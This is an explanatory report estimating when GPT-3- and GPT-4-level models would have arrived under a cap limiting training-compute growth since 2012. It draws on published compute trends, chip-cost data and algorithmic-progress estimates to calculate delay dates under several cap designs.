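# When GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have arrived if training compute had grown more slowly since 2012

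## What is being asked, and what does the training-compute record since 2012 show?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown about four- or fivefold a year since 2012. Many histories of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) begin that year with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues put the growth for leading systems at 350 million-fold over thirteen years. Doubling every year would have produced about 8,000-fold growth over the same length of time.

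Suppose a rule had held growth to that slower rate. How much later would models as capable as GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023, have arrived? The question matters for policy because compute is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can count and withhold. Chips are physical goods, and a handful of firms make them. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of a public reserve of compute, which governments could use to adjust the pace of AI progress. Anyone who proposes a limit of this kind should estimate how much delay it would cause, and that estimate can be tested only against the past. Nobody can rerun the years after 2012 under a cap, so every estimated date depends on assumptions about what researchers would have done instead.

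### What compute measures and what it buys

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Compute in this sense is a total and should not be confused with a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about four hundred times what AlexNet took. (Real training runs reach only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, often about a third.)

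Compute matters because researchers have found scaling laws that relate the size of a training run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, say, the next word of a text. Loss falls as a power of compute, L = a × C^(−b), and for language models the exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a model with a loss of 4.0 gets to 3.6 with ten times the compute and to 3.2 with a hundred times. (Fitted versions of the law often add a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly.) Reducing loss at a steady rate therefore takes exponential growth in compute, so a limit on compute's growth rate would limit the speed of progress.

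Better methods and better data also lower the loss. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. For example, OpenAI found that the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, beat a translation network from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, so the gain on that task was at least 61.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, defines a run's effective compute in a newsletter on software progress as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A run of 10²² FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP. Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, which took about as much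 training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The definition treats the efficiency gain as equal for small and large runs, and the counterfactual depends heavily on whether that is true.

### The record

The table lists landmark systems with their estimated training compute. The last column gives the calculated size of the largest run possible in the same month if training compute had doubled once a year, starting from AlexNet.

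| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Permitted at one doubling a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | above 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | below 10²³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
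| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |

The AlexNet figure comes from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who estimated it in two ways. Counting the operations in the network gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying the speed of AlexNet's two graphics chips by five or six days of training, at an assumed one-third utilisation, gave 5 × 10¹⁷. They also estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

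The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4 estimate from the hardware and the length of training, and rates it "low-precision". Its 2024 study of compute growth puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the table's figure rounded. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The record is less complete towards the end. Epoch AI's list has no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers disclosed too little and the models use so much computing to answer questions that their training compute can't be reliably inferred from test scores.

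Epoch AI grades the training-compute estimates in its database and expects "confident" ones to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. A factor of 3 is eight months of growth when compute grows fivefold a year, but nineteen months when it doubles each year. An error that matters little for describing the actual record can therefore shift a date more than twice as far in the slower-growth scenario.

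The estimates cover only final training runs, because papers seldom report how much computing went into earlier trials.

### Why estimates of the growth rate differ

Training compute grew by a factor of about a billion from AlexNet to Grok 4. That is thirty doublings in under thirteen years, or one every five months. Published estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to about ten, mostly because analysts included different models.

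Amodei and Hernandez found, from about fifteen systems, that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew roughly tenfold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems and found slower growth. For most models, compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (about 4.3-fold a year). For a separate group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015, it doubled every 9.9 months (about 2.3-fold a year). In the same data, compute before 2010 doubled only every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved.

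The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. When Sevilla and colleagues cut their data to roughly the period that OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The difference comes from where the series ends. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both date from 2017, and according to Epoch AI they used over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Most of it went into simulating games to generate training data, so the two models fit poorly in a series that otherwise leads to language models. They steepen the trend in a series that ends with them, while in a longer series they make the growth that follows look flat. Alex Lyzhov, whose follow-up Sevilla and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier, and concluded that growth had stalled.

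Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the very large models as a separate class, though they admit that they first chose its members by eye and set the statistical threshold afterwards. Epoch AI's 2024 follow-up study dropped this class and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes the two AlphaGo systems, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

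Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, but these models started far below the frontier and were catching up. From about the release of GPT-3, training compute for the ten largest language models grew 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 5-fold a year since 2020.

Growth of four- to fivefold a year therefore seems a fair description of the record. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP; at fivefold, it would have taken 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. The tenfold rate of 2018 fits later models badly. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used more than ten thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. Using that rate as the historical baseline would greatly exaggerate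 how much growth a cap would have removed.

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown around 2018 to the need for large dedicated clusters and better hardware beyond about 10²² FLOP. Before that, experiments had been small relative to the available computing power, and developers could scale up quickly with modest clusters of chips. If that is right, a cap starting in 2012 would have cut short a period when developers could easily catch up with the available computing power.

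### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Training compute grew because developers spent more each year and each dollar bought more computation. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5-fold a year, while compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The ratio of these two rates implies that the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.4-fold a year. This is close to a separate measurement on the same Epoch AI page, which shows the performance per dollar of AI chips rising 49% a year since 2023.

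Growth rates multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to split the growth in compute into its sources. Spending accounts for nearly four fifths of that growth using the recent figures, and about three fifths using the older cost estimate.

Epoch AI also divided the growth since 2018 into three physical causes. The number of chips in a run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of training 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These multiply to a little less than the measured total of 4.17-fold because few models have data on all three. Faster chips contributed least, which agrees with Amodei and Hernandez, who in 2018 attributed the trend mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and to a willingness to pay for them.

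Under a cap of one doubling a year, the slowdown would therefore have come almost entirely from spending. If computation had still become 1.4 to 1.5 times cheaper each year, buying newer chips would have used up most of the allowed growth, and the budget of the largest run could have grown by about 35 to 40% a year instead of 140 or 250%. Chips might have improved more slowly with fewer buyers for very large clusters, which would have left budgets a little more room to grow.

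### One doubling a year from AlexNet

The ceiling in any month is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP multiplied by 2 to the power of the number of years since September 2012. By December 2026, 14.25 years later, it has grown by a factor of about 19,500, to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 34 times as much compute, and GPT-4 about 2,300 times as much. The real model closest to that ceiling is RoBERTa Large, a language model from Facebook and the University of Washington. Epoch AI dates it to July 2019 and estimates its training compute at 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

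GPT-2 almost certainly lies below the line, although OpenAI never published its training compute. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. To use 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, OpenAI would have had to train it on about a trillion tokens, or about a hundred passes through its 40 gigabytes of training text.

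Under this rule, the largest training run permitted at the end of 2026 would use an amount of compute between that of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Fifty A100 chips could complete it in a week at full speed, or about 150 at realistic speed. Heim and colleagues argue that compute is governable partly because advanced training requires tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. A ceiling this low would have applied to university departments and been much harder to enforce. The exercise assumes that everyone complied.

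The cap would have started to constrain training early. OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimates that Seq2Seq, a translation network that Google researchers presented in late 2014, took 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, more than three times what the rule would have allowed by then. The original Transformer of June 2017 would have been within the limit, which would have reached 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI lists it among results that needed only modest compute, at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

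The starting level is also a choice, and each doubling of it brings every later date forward by a year. AlexNet is the conventional starting point, but it was not an especially large computation for its time. Epoch AI lists a 2007 language model, SB-LM, at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times as much as AlexNet. If a regulator in 2012 had used SB-LM as the baseline, every later date would be about a year and a half earlier. OpenAI gives its own estimates a margin of error of a factor of two to three, which could shift the dates by about the same amount.

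### What a cap could apply to

A growth cap would prohibit training runs above a compute ceiling and raise that ceiling each year by a fixed factor. Existing rules on training compute instead set thresholds that don't change from year to year, and a developer who meets the obligations may exceed them by any amount. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it obliges the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

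The simplest version is a run cap, which limits only individual training runs. Developers could still run any number of experiments below the cap and serve finished models to any number of customers. A total-compute cap would limit all the computing power that developers use for research and training, including experiments. The difference between the two is large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A run cap would have left most spending of this kind lawful, including spending on finding better methods.

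The choice of cap therefore affects the right assumption about software progress. In the independent case, methods and data improve as fast under the cap as they did in reality. In the dependent case, software progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth. The independent case is at least arguable for a run cap, since researchers would have kept their experiments and gained a strong reason to look for efficiency, but it is much harder to believe for a total-compute cap.

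A cap could also apply to effective compute, so that better methods use up part of the allowance. If methods became three times as efficient every year and the rule let effective compute double, the raw compute of the largest permitted run would have to shrink by a third each year. This option tracks capability more closely than the others, but it looks close to unworkable. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Epoch AI has gathered estimates of how fast methods improve, and their uncertainty ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so a regulator could hardly tell whether a given run was legal. The historical question is most naturally about a run cap.

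### What counts as GPT-3-level

"As capable as GPT-3" can mean at least three things, which give different dates. A new model could have the same loss, meaning it predicts text as well as GPT-3. It could get the same score on a benchmark such as MMLU. Or it could match GPT-3 on task length, meaning it completes tasks that take a skilled person the same amount of time, with the same reliability.

Benchmark scores and task length are closer to what people care about, but they also depend on things that a cap on training runs would hardly affect. Developers can choose training data to suit a test. They can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or training it further on instructions and feedback. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If compute were allowed to double once a year, that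 increase would take 2.3 to 4.3 years. The choice of measure matters most for GPT-3, which OpenAI first released with few of these enhancements. A model that followed instructions as usefully as GPT-3 did might have arrived years before one that matched its loss. The effect should be smaller for GPT-4, because the released model already included many of the enhancements.

The workable way to date a match with GPT-3 or GPT-4 is by equal loss, using effective compute as a proxy. A capped model is GPT-3-level once its effective compute reaches 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4-level once it reaches 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with efficiency measured relative to the methods of the original model's time. The proxy is reasonable but loose. When Epoch AI tried to infer models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone, using models of similar efficiency, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average,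 which is a little over a year of growth at one doubling a year.

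## On simple arithmetic, when would GPT-3 and GPT-4 have arrived?

### A published calculation

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, calculated when it could have been released under a cap on training compute growth. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year is growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo wanted governments and companies to rally around this target as they had around the 2°C limit on global warming, and deliberately left open which policies would achieve it.

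The ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022. In year Y it stands at

log₁₀(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

Nardo put GPT-4's training compute at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a base-10 logarithm of 25.447. The ceiling therefore has to rise by 1.447 orders of magnitude, which takes 7.24 years at 0.2 a year. Nardo's answer is 29 March 2029, six years after the real release, and the arithmetic is correct. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead gives August 2028.

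The starting level is realistic. Epoch AI lists a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2021 and Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2022. PaLM would have exceeded the limit, so Google would have had to wait until the end of 2023 to train it.

Nardo's cap doesn't apply to raw training compute, though. It applies to what Nardo calls the effective training footprint. If a major new method divides the compute needed for a given test score by some factor r, the footprint of every model that uses the method goes up by the same factor. This is a cap on effective compute in all but name, so better methods can't bring GPT-4 forward. (The definition also closes some loopholes. A model built on top of another inherits its footprint, for example, so a developer could not split one large run into two smaller ones.)

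That clause moves the date by years. Suppose the same cap limited raw compute, and software progress cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In March 2023 the ceiling would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 used 16 times that much by Nardo's figure. Each year after that, the ceiling would rise 1.58-fold and the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall to a third, so the gap would shrink by a factor of 4.75 a year and close after 1.8 years, around the end of 2024.

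A strict reading of the footprint gives GPT-4 a much later date. Nardo used GPT-4's raw compute, without adjusting for better methods found between January 2022 and its release. If methods improve threefold a year, that adjustment multiplies the footprint by 3.7, to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and moves the date to early 2032. With the same growth rate and starting level, GPT-4 can therefore arrive in 2024, 2029 or 2032, depending on how the rule treats better methods. In a comment on Nardo's post, one reader proposed instead limiting the yearly rise in benchmark scores, which developers already measure.

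### One doubling a year from AlexNet, on raw compute

The next case caps growth in training compute at one doubling a year, starting with AlexNet. Epoch AI dates AlexNet to 30 September 2012, GPT-3 to 28 May 2020 and GPT-4 to 15 March 2023.

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 660,000 times as much as AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷. That is 19.3 doublings, so the ceiling reaches GPT-3's compute 19.3 years after AlexNet, at the end of January 2032. GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much compute as AlexNet, or 25.4 doublings, so the ceiling reaches its compute at the end of February 2038. These dates and the ones that follow are new calculations from Epoch AI's release dates and compute estimates, not published figures.

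On these dates, a developer could lawfully repeat the original training runs exactly. The delays are 11.7 years for GPT-3 and 15 years for GPT-4. These dates are very pessimistic estimates of when equally capable models would have appeared, because they are based on developers in 2032 having no better methods than OpenAI had in 2020.

### A general rule

Measuring growth in doublings lets the calculation include better methods as well as compute. T is the number of years from the start of the cap to the model's actual release. Over that period, training compute actually doubled an average of g times per year, and software progress doubled efficiency an average of s times per year. Under the cap, these two rates are g′ and s′.

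Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so its doublings add. By the time of the actual release, the real world had gone through T(g + s) doublings of effective compute since the cap's starting date. After N years, the capped world has gone through N(g′ + s′). The capped world matches the model when the two are equal, which gives

N = T(g + s) / (g′ + s′)

The raw-compute dates are the special case in which s and s′ are both zero.

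In the independent case, software progress keeps its historical pace, so s′ = s. The compute needed falls threefold each year, which equals log₂ 3, or 1.58, doublings of efficiency a year. If compute itself doubles once a year, the denominator is 1 + 1.58 = 2.58.

For GPT-3, T is 7.66 years. Compute doubled 19.3 times in that period and efficiency 12.1 times, for a total of 31.5 doublings. At the capped world's rate of 2.58 doublings a year, those take 12.2 years, so a GPT-3-level model arrives in early December 2024. For GPT-4, T is 10.45 years. Compute doubled 25.4 times and efficiency 16.6 times, for a total of 42.0 doublings. Those take 16.2 years in the capped world, so a GPT-4-level model arrives in the last days of 2028.

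The same result follows from how quickly the gap between GPT-3 and the cap closes. GPT-3 used about 3,200 times as much training compute as the cap allowed in May 2020. After that, the cap doubles each year and the compute needed to match GPT-3 falls by a factor of three, so the gap shrinks by a factor of six each year.

| Date | Ceiling (FLOP) | Needed to match GPT-3 (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
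| May 2020 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3,200-fold |
| May 2021 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 540-fold |
| May 2022 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²² | 90-fold |
| May 2023 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²² | 15-fold |
| May 2024 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 2.5-fold |
| December 2024 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | none |

GPT-4 started about 30,000 times too large in March 2023, and at sixfold a year that gap takes 5.8 years to close.

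In the independent case, the delay is T(g − g′) / (g′ + s). The numerator has no software term because the capped world gets the efficiency gains made before the actual release on the same dates, so they don't affect the delay. The delay does depend on how fast methods and data improve after the actual release, from 2020 to 2024 for GPT-3 and from 2023 to 2028 for GPT-4. About two of those years haven't happened yet, so the GPT-4 date is partly a forecast.

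The threefold figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, GPT-4 arrives in May 2029. Across the interval, its date ranges over about four years, from April 2027 to May 2031, and GPT-3's ranges from August 2023 to October 2026. Both models would arrive much later if software progress had slowed in proportion to compute growth (the dependent case) instead of independently of it. Then s′ would equal s × g′/g and the rule would reduce to Tg/g′, which gives the raw-compute dates of 2032 for GPT-3 and 2038 for GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this kind of proportionality from a model in which the compute spent on experiments drives software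 progress.

### Slower and faster caps

One doubling a year is an arbitrary choice, so the table gives the dates for other caps that start with AlexNet. In the independent case, software progress is threefold a year.

| Growth allowed per year | GPT-3, raw compute | GPT-3, independent case | GPT-4, raw compute | GPT-4, independent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | October 2045 | April 2027 | March 2056 | February 2032 |
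| 2-fold | January 2032 | December 2024 | February 2038 | December 2028 |
| 3-fold | December 2024 | September 2022 | October 2028 | December 2025 |
| 4-fold | May 2022 | July 2021 | June 2025 | June 2024 |

On raw compute, the choice of rate is almost everything. Moving from 3-fold to 1.5-fold delays GPT-4 by another 27 years. In the independent case the same change costs about six years, because software progress contributes 1.58 doublings a year whatever the cap allows. That contribution also limits how long any growth cap could have held GPT-4 back. Even if the largest permitted run had stayed at AlexNet's size for ever, efficiency gains of threefold a year would in theory have delivered GPT-4-level effective compute in 2039. (Nobody should believe that one. It would mean training a GPT-4-level model with only as much compute as AlexNet took, and it mostly shows how badly the arithmetic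 behaves at the extremes.)

The 1.5-fold row is close to what would have happened if the trend from before deep learning had continued. Nardo equates the target with the growth rate before AlexNet, but the 21-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for that period is about 1.5-fold a year, a little below Nardo's 1.58. Chip performance per dollar improved at about the same rate, so under this cap the budget of the largest run would hardly have grown after 2012. Under the 3-fold cap, budgets could have roughly doubled each year, not far below the 2.4-fold annual rise that Cottier and colleagues estimate took place.

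One reader of Nardo's post argued for a limit that grows slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, because a slower limit would always leave a large stock of computing power that nobody may use for a single run. Anyone willing to break the rule could then jump far ahead. Another reader pointed out that doubling every 18 months already meets this condition, but only just. The caps in the table also meet it, or nearly do, but they start so low that they still leave a very large gap. By March 2023, a developer who ignored the two-fold cap could have trained a model as large as the one OpenAI actually trained, which was 30,000 times larger than the cap would have allowed.

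In the last row, capping growth at fourfold a year delays both models by more than a year in the independent case, even though Epoch AI measured about that rate for frontier models after 2018. This is because the cap starts from AlexNet, which was a fairly modest training run for its time. Training compute therefore grew faster than the general trend between AlexNet and the later models, at 5.7-fold a year to GPT-3 and 5.4-fold a year to GPT-4. Roughly a year of the delay in every row comes from starting the cap at such a small model.

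### When the cap begins

If methods are held fixed, Nardo's cap would allow GPT-4 in August 2028 on Epoch AI's estimate, nine and a half years before the AlexNet cap would. Nardo's cap grows more slowly than one doubling a year, but it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2022, when the AlexNet cap would have stood at 2.9 × 10²⁰, about 3,500 times lower.

The table shows the effect of capping growth in training compute at one doubling a year from three starting points. AlphaGo Lee is the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

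| Cap starts with | GPT-3, raw compute | GPT-3, independent case | GPT-4, raw compute | GPT-4, independent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | January 2032 | December 2024 | February 2038 | December 2028 |
| AlphaGo Lee, January 2016 | June 2023 | July 2021 | July 2029 | August 2025 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | no delay | no delay | June 2026 | June 2024 |

A cap that starts with GPT-3 delays GPT-4 by only fifteen months in the independent case, and by a little over three years on raw compute. Starting the cap with AlphaGo Lee, only three years and four months after AlexNet, more than halves the delay to both models compared with starting it in 2012. AlphaGo Lee took about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, while a cap in force since 2012 would have allowed only a tenfold increase by then.

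Real training compute grew by an average of about 2.4 doublings a year between AlexNet and GPT-4. Each year a regulator waits to impose the cap therefore permanently raises the ceiling by about 1.4 doublings. Each year of delay makes GPT-4 arrive 1.4 years earlier on raw compute, and nearly seven months earlier in the independent case.

This gives anyone who dislikes the cap a reason to stall, which is why Nardo tied the ceiling to a fixed past date rather than the day of an agreement. One commenter thought that setting the ceiling below an existing model made adoption much less likely, because every developer without such a model would have to accept second place until 2029. Likewise, an estimate of how much a cap "since 2012" would have slowed AI depends heavily on whether the cap actually limited developers from 2012, at that year's level.

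### What the dates take for granted

The rule assumes that developers always train at the limit, but they haven't always done so. A cap of one doubling a year, starting from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, would have permitted a run of GPT-3's size by the end of 2018, a year and a half before GPT-3 came out. But according to Epoch AI, no developer published another model at a similar scale to AlphaGo Zero until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this largely to market pressure, since a bigger run would have taken more time.

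The assumption that someone would have spent the full allowance on predicting text is easier to defend under a low cap than in the real world. Money and time would have stopped almost no one, because even in December 2024 eight A100 chips could have finished the largest lawful run in a month. Thousands of teams could have trained at the limit in every field at once, and it seems likely that some of them would have chosen to predict text. If they had used only half of the allowance, the dates would be a year later on raw compute and less than five months later in the independent case.

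Errors in the compute estimates also shift the independent dates less than the raw-compute dates. The estimate for GPT-4 is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute derives such figures, uses it as the example of a "speculative" estimate, the grade with the widest margin of error. A 30-fold error would shift the raw-compute date by five years and the independent date by just under two. Pegging the cap's starting level to the 2007 language model SB-LM instead of AlexNet brings the independent dates forward by about seven months, compared with a year and a half for the raw-compute dates.

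The other assumption is that capability depends only on effective compute, so that a small run with good methods is as capable as a large run with poor ones. Whitfill and colleagues build the same assumption into their model, and there is no simple rule without it. The independent dates depend heavily on it. They require a developer in December 2024 to match GPT-3 with 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 140 times less than OpenAI used. Four years later, a developer must match GPT-4 with 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, 580 times less than the original and less than an eighth of what GPT-3 used. The threefold rate implies both figures only if efficiency gains are as large in small runs as in large ones, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that gains in small runs have been much smaller.

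## How fast did better methods and data cut the compute needed?

In the independent case, GPT-3 arrives in December 2024 and GPT-4 in December 2028, assuming the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Researchers can measure that fall by retraining old and new networks until they reach the same score and comparing the compute each one took. They can also collect published results for many models and fit an equation that separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of its date. Retraining gives a cleaner comparison but is expensive for large models, and nearly all the estimates for language models come from fitted equations.

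### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, the field's standard test. A network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year. By 2018 the reduction was 25-fold. They multiplied that by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold in six years. They thought the 25-fold figure was conservative, but were unsure how well it represented AI as a whole.

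Their measurement shows how little compute later methods need to reach an old level of performance, which is what a developer under a compute cap would care about. One could instead measure how much more compute the old methods would need to reach the new level. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that the two measurements can differ. They agree only if a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

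The estimate also depends on whether it comes from retraining models or from fitting an equation. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses a fitted equation to attribute about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The same line of work found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year, which is much faster than Hernandez and Brown found by retraining models in the same field.

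### The main estimate for language models

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and seven colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They collected results for more than 400 language models, mainly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's size, amount of training text, date and score, which they had for 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. The scores measure how well a model predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles or of the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They used at most three models from any paper so that no single project would dominate the result.

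Their starting point is a scaling law that treats a model's size and its training data separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor that the loss can't fall below, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and its training data, so a model trained Y years after the reference date performs as if it had N × e^(α′Y) parameters and D × e^(β′Y) tokens, where α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. They chose the rates with which a single law best fits both old and new models.

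Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so gains in effective parameters (N) and effective data (D) multiply. For example, if better methods doubled effective data every 12 months and effective parameters every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the final version of the paper, their preferred equation implies that the compute needed halved every 6.1 months, and pooling many versions gives 7.5 months. The abstract rounds this to about 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, though the researchers are sceptical of the fast end. The interval is much wider than in the first preprint because they had updated the data. Ho has written that a reader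 later found a bug in the code, which did not change the numbers much.

There are only weak signs that the pace of progress changed over time. Splitting the data at the start of 2017 makes progress look much faster afterwards, but splitting it at other years shows only a slight speed-up. The sample is too small to detect modest changes.

Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a halving every 7.5 months compounds to about 22,000-fold. Ho's team call this extrapolation naive, with good reason, since they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. That is partly because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enormous amounts of compute. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time, and at the preferred equation's 6.1 months it would exceed 200,000-fold.

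The estimate has other limits that matter for a cap. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers train the model on instructions, human feedback or problems with checkable answers. It also can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better data. In a summary of the work, Epoch AI warns against naively applying the result to models trained on small compute budgets, which are what a cap would impose, because the benefit of an innovation depends on the size of the run.

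### Why the shares don't describe a world with less compute

Ho's team also estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by 22,000, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about three fifths of that growth.

For a second division they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory. It adds the causes of an improvement one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each cause contributes. They applied it to the fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is calculated from the loss. Bigger models and more data got 60 to 95% of the credit, and better algorithms got 5 to 40%. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the share for using data more efficiently is 24%. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, it is only 7%. (They offer these individual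 figures as illustrations.)

Even if the fitted equation is exactly right, the field could have made more than 5 to 40% of its progress without any growth in compute. Suppose perplexity starts at 100, compute growth alone would cut it to a quarter, and better methods alone would cut it in half. Together they cut it to 12.5, a fall of 87.5. Methods account for a fall of 50 if they come first (from 100 to 50) and 12.5 if they come last (from 25 to 12.5). The average is 31.25, so methods get 36% of the credit. But with no compute growth, methods would still have cut perplexity by 50, which is 57% of the total fall.

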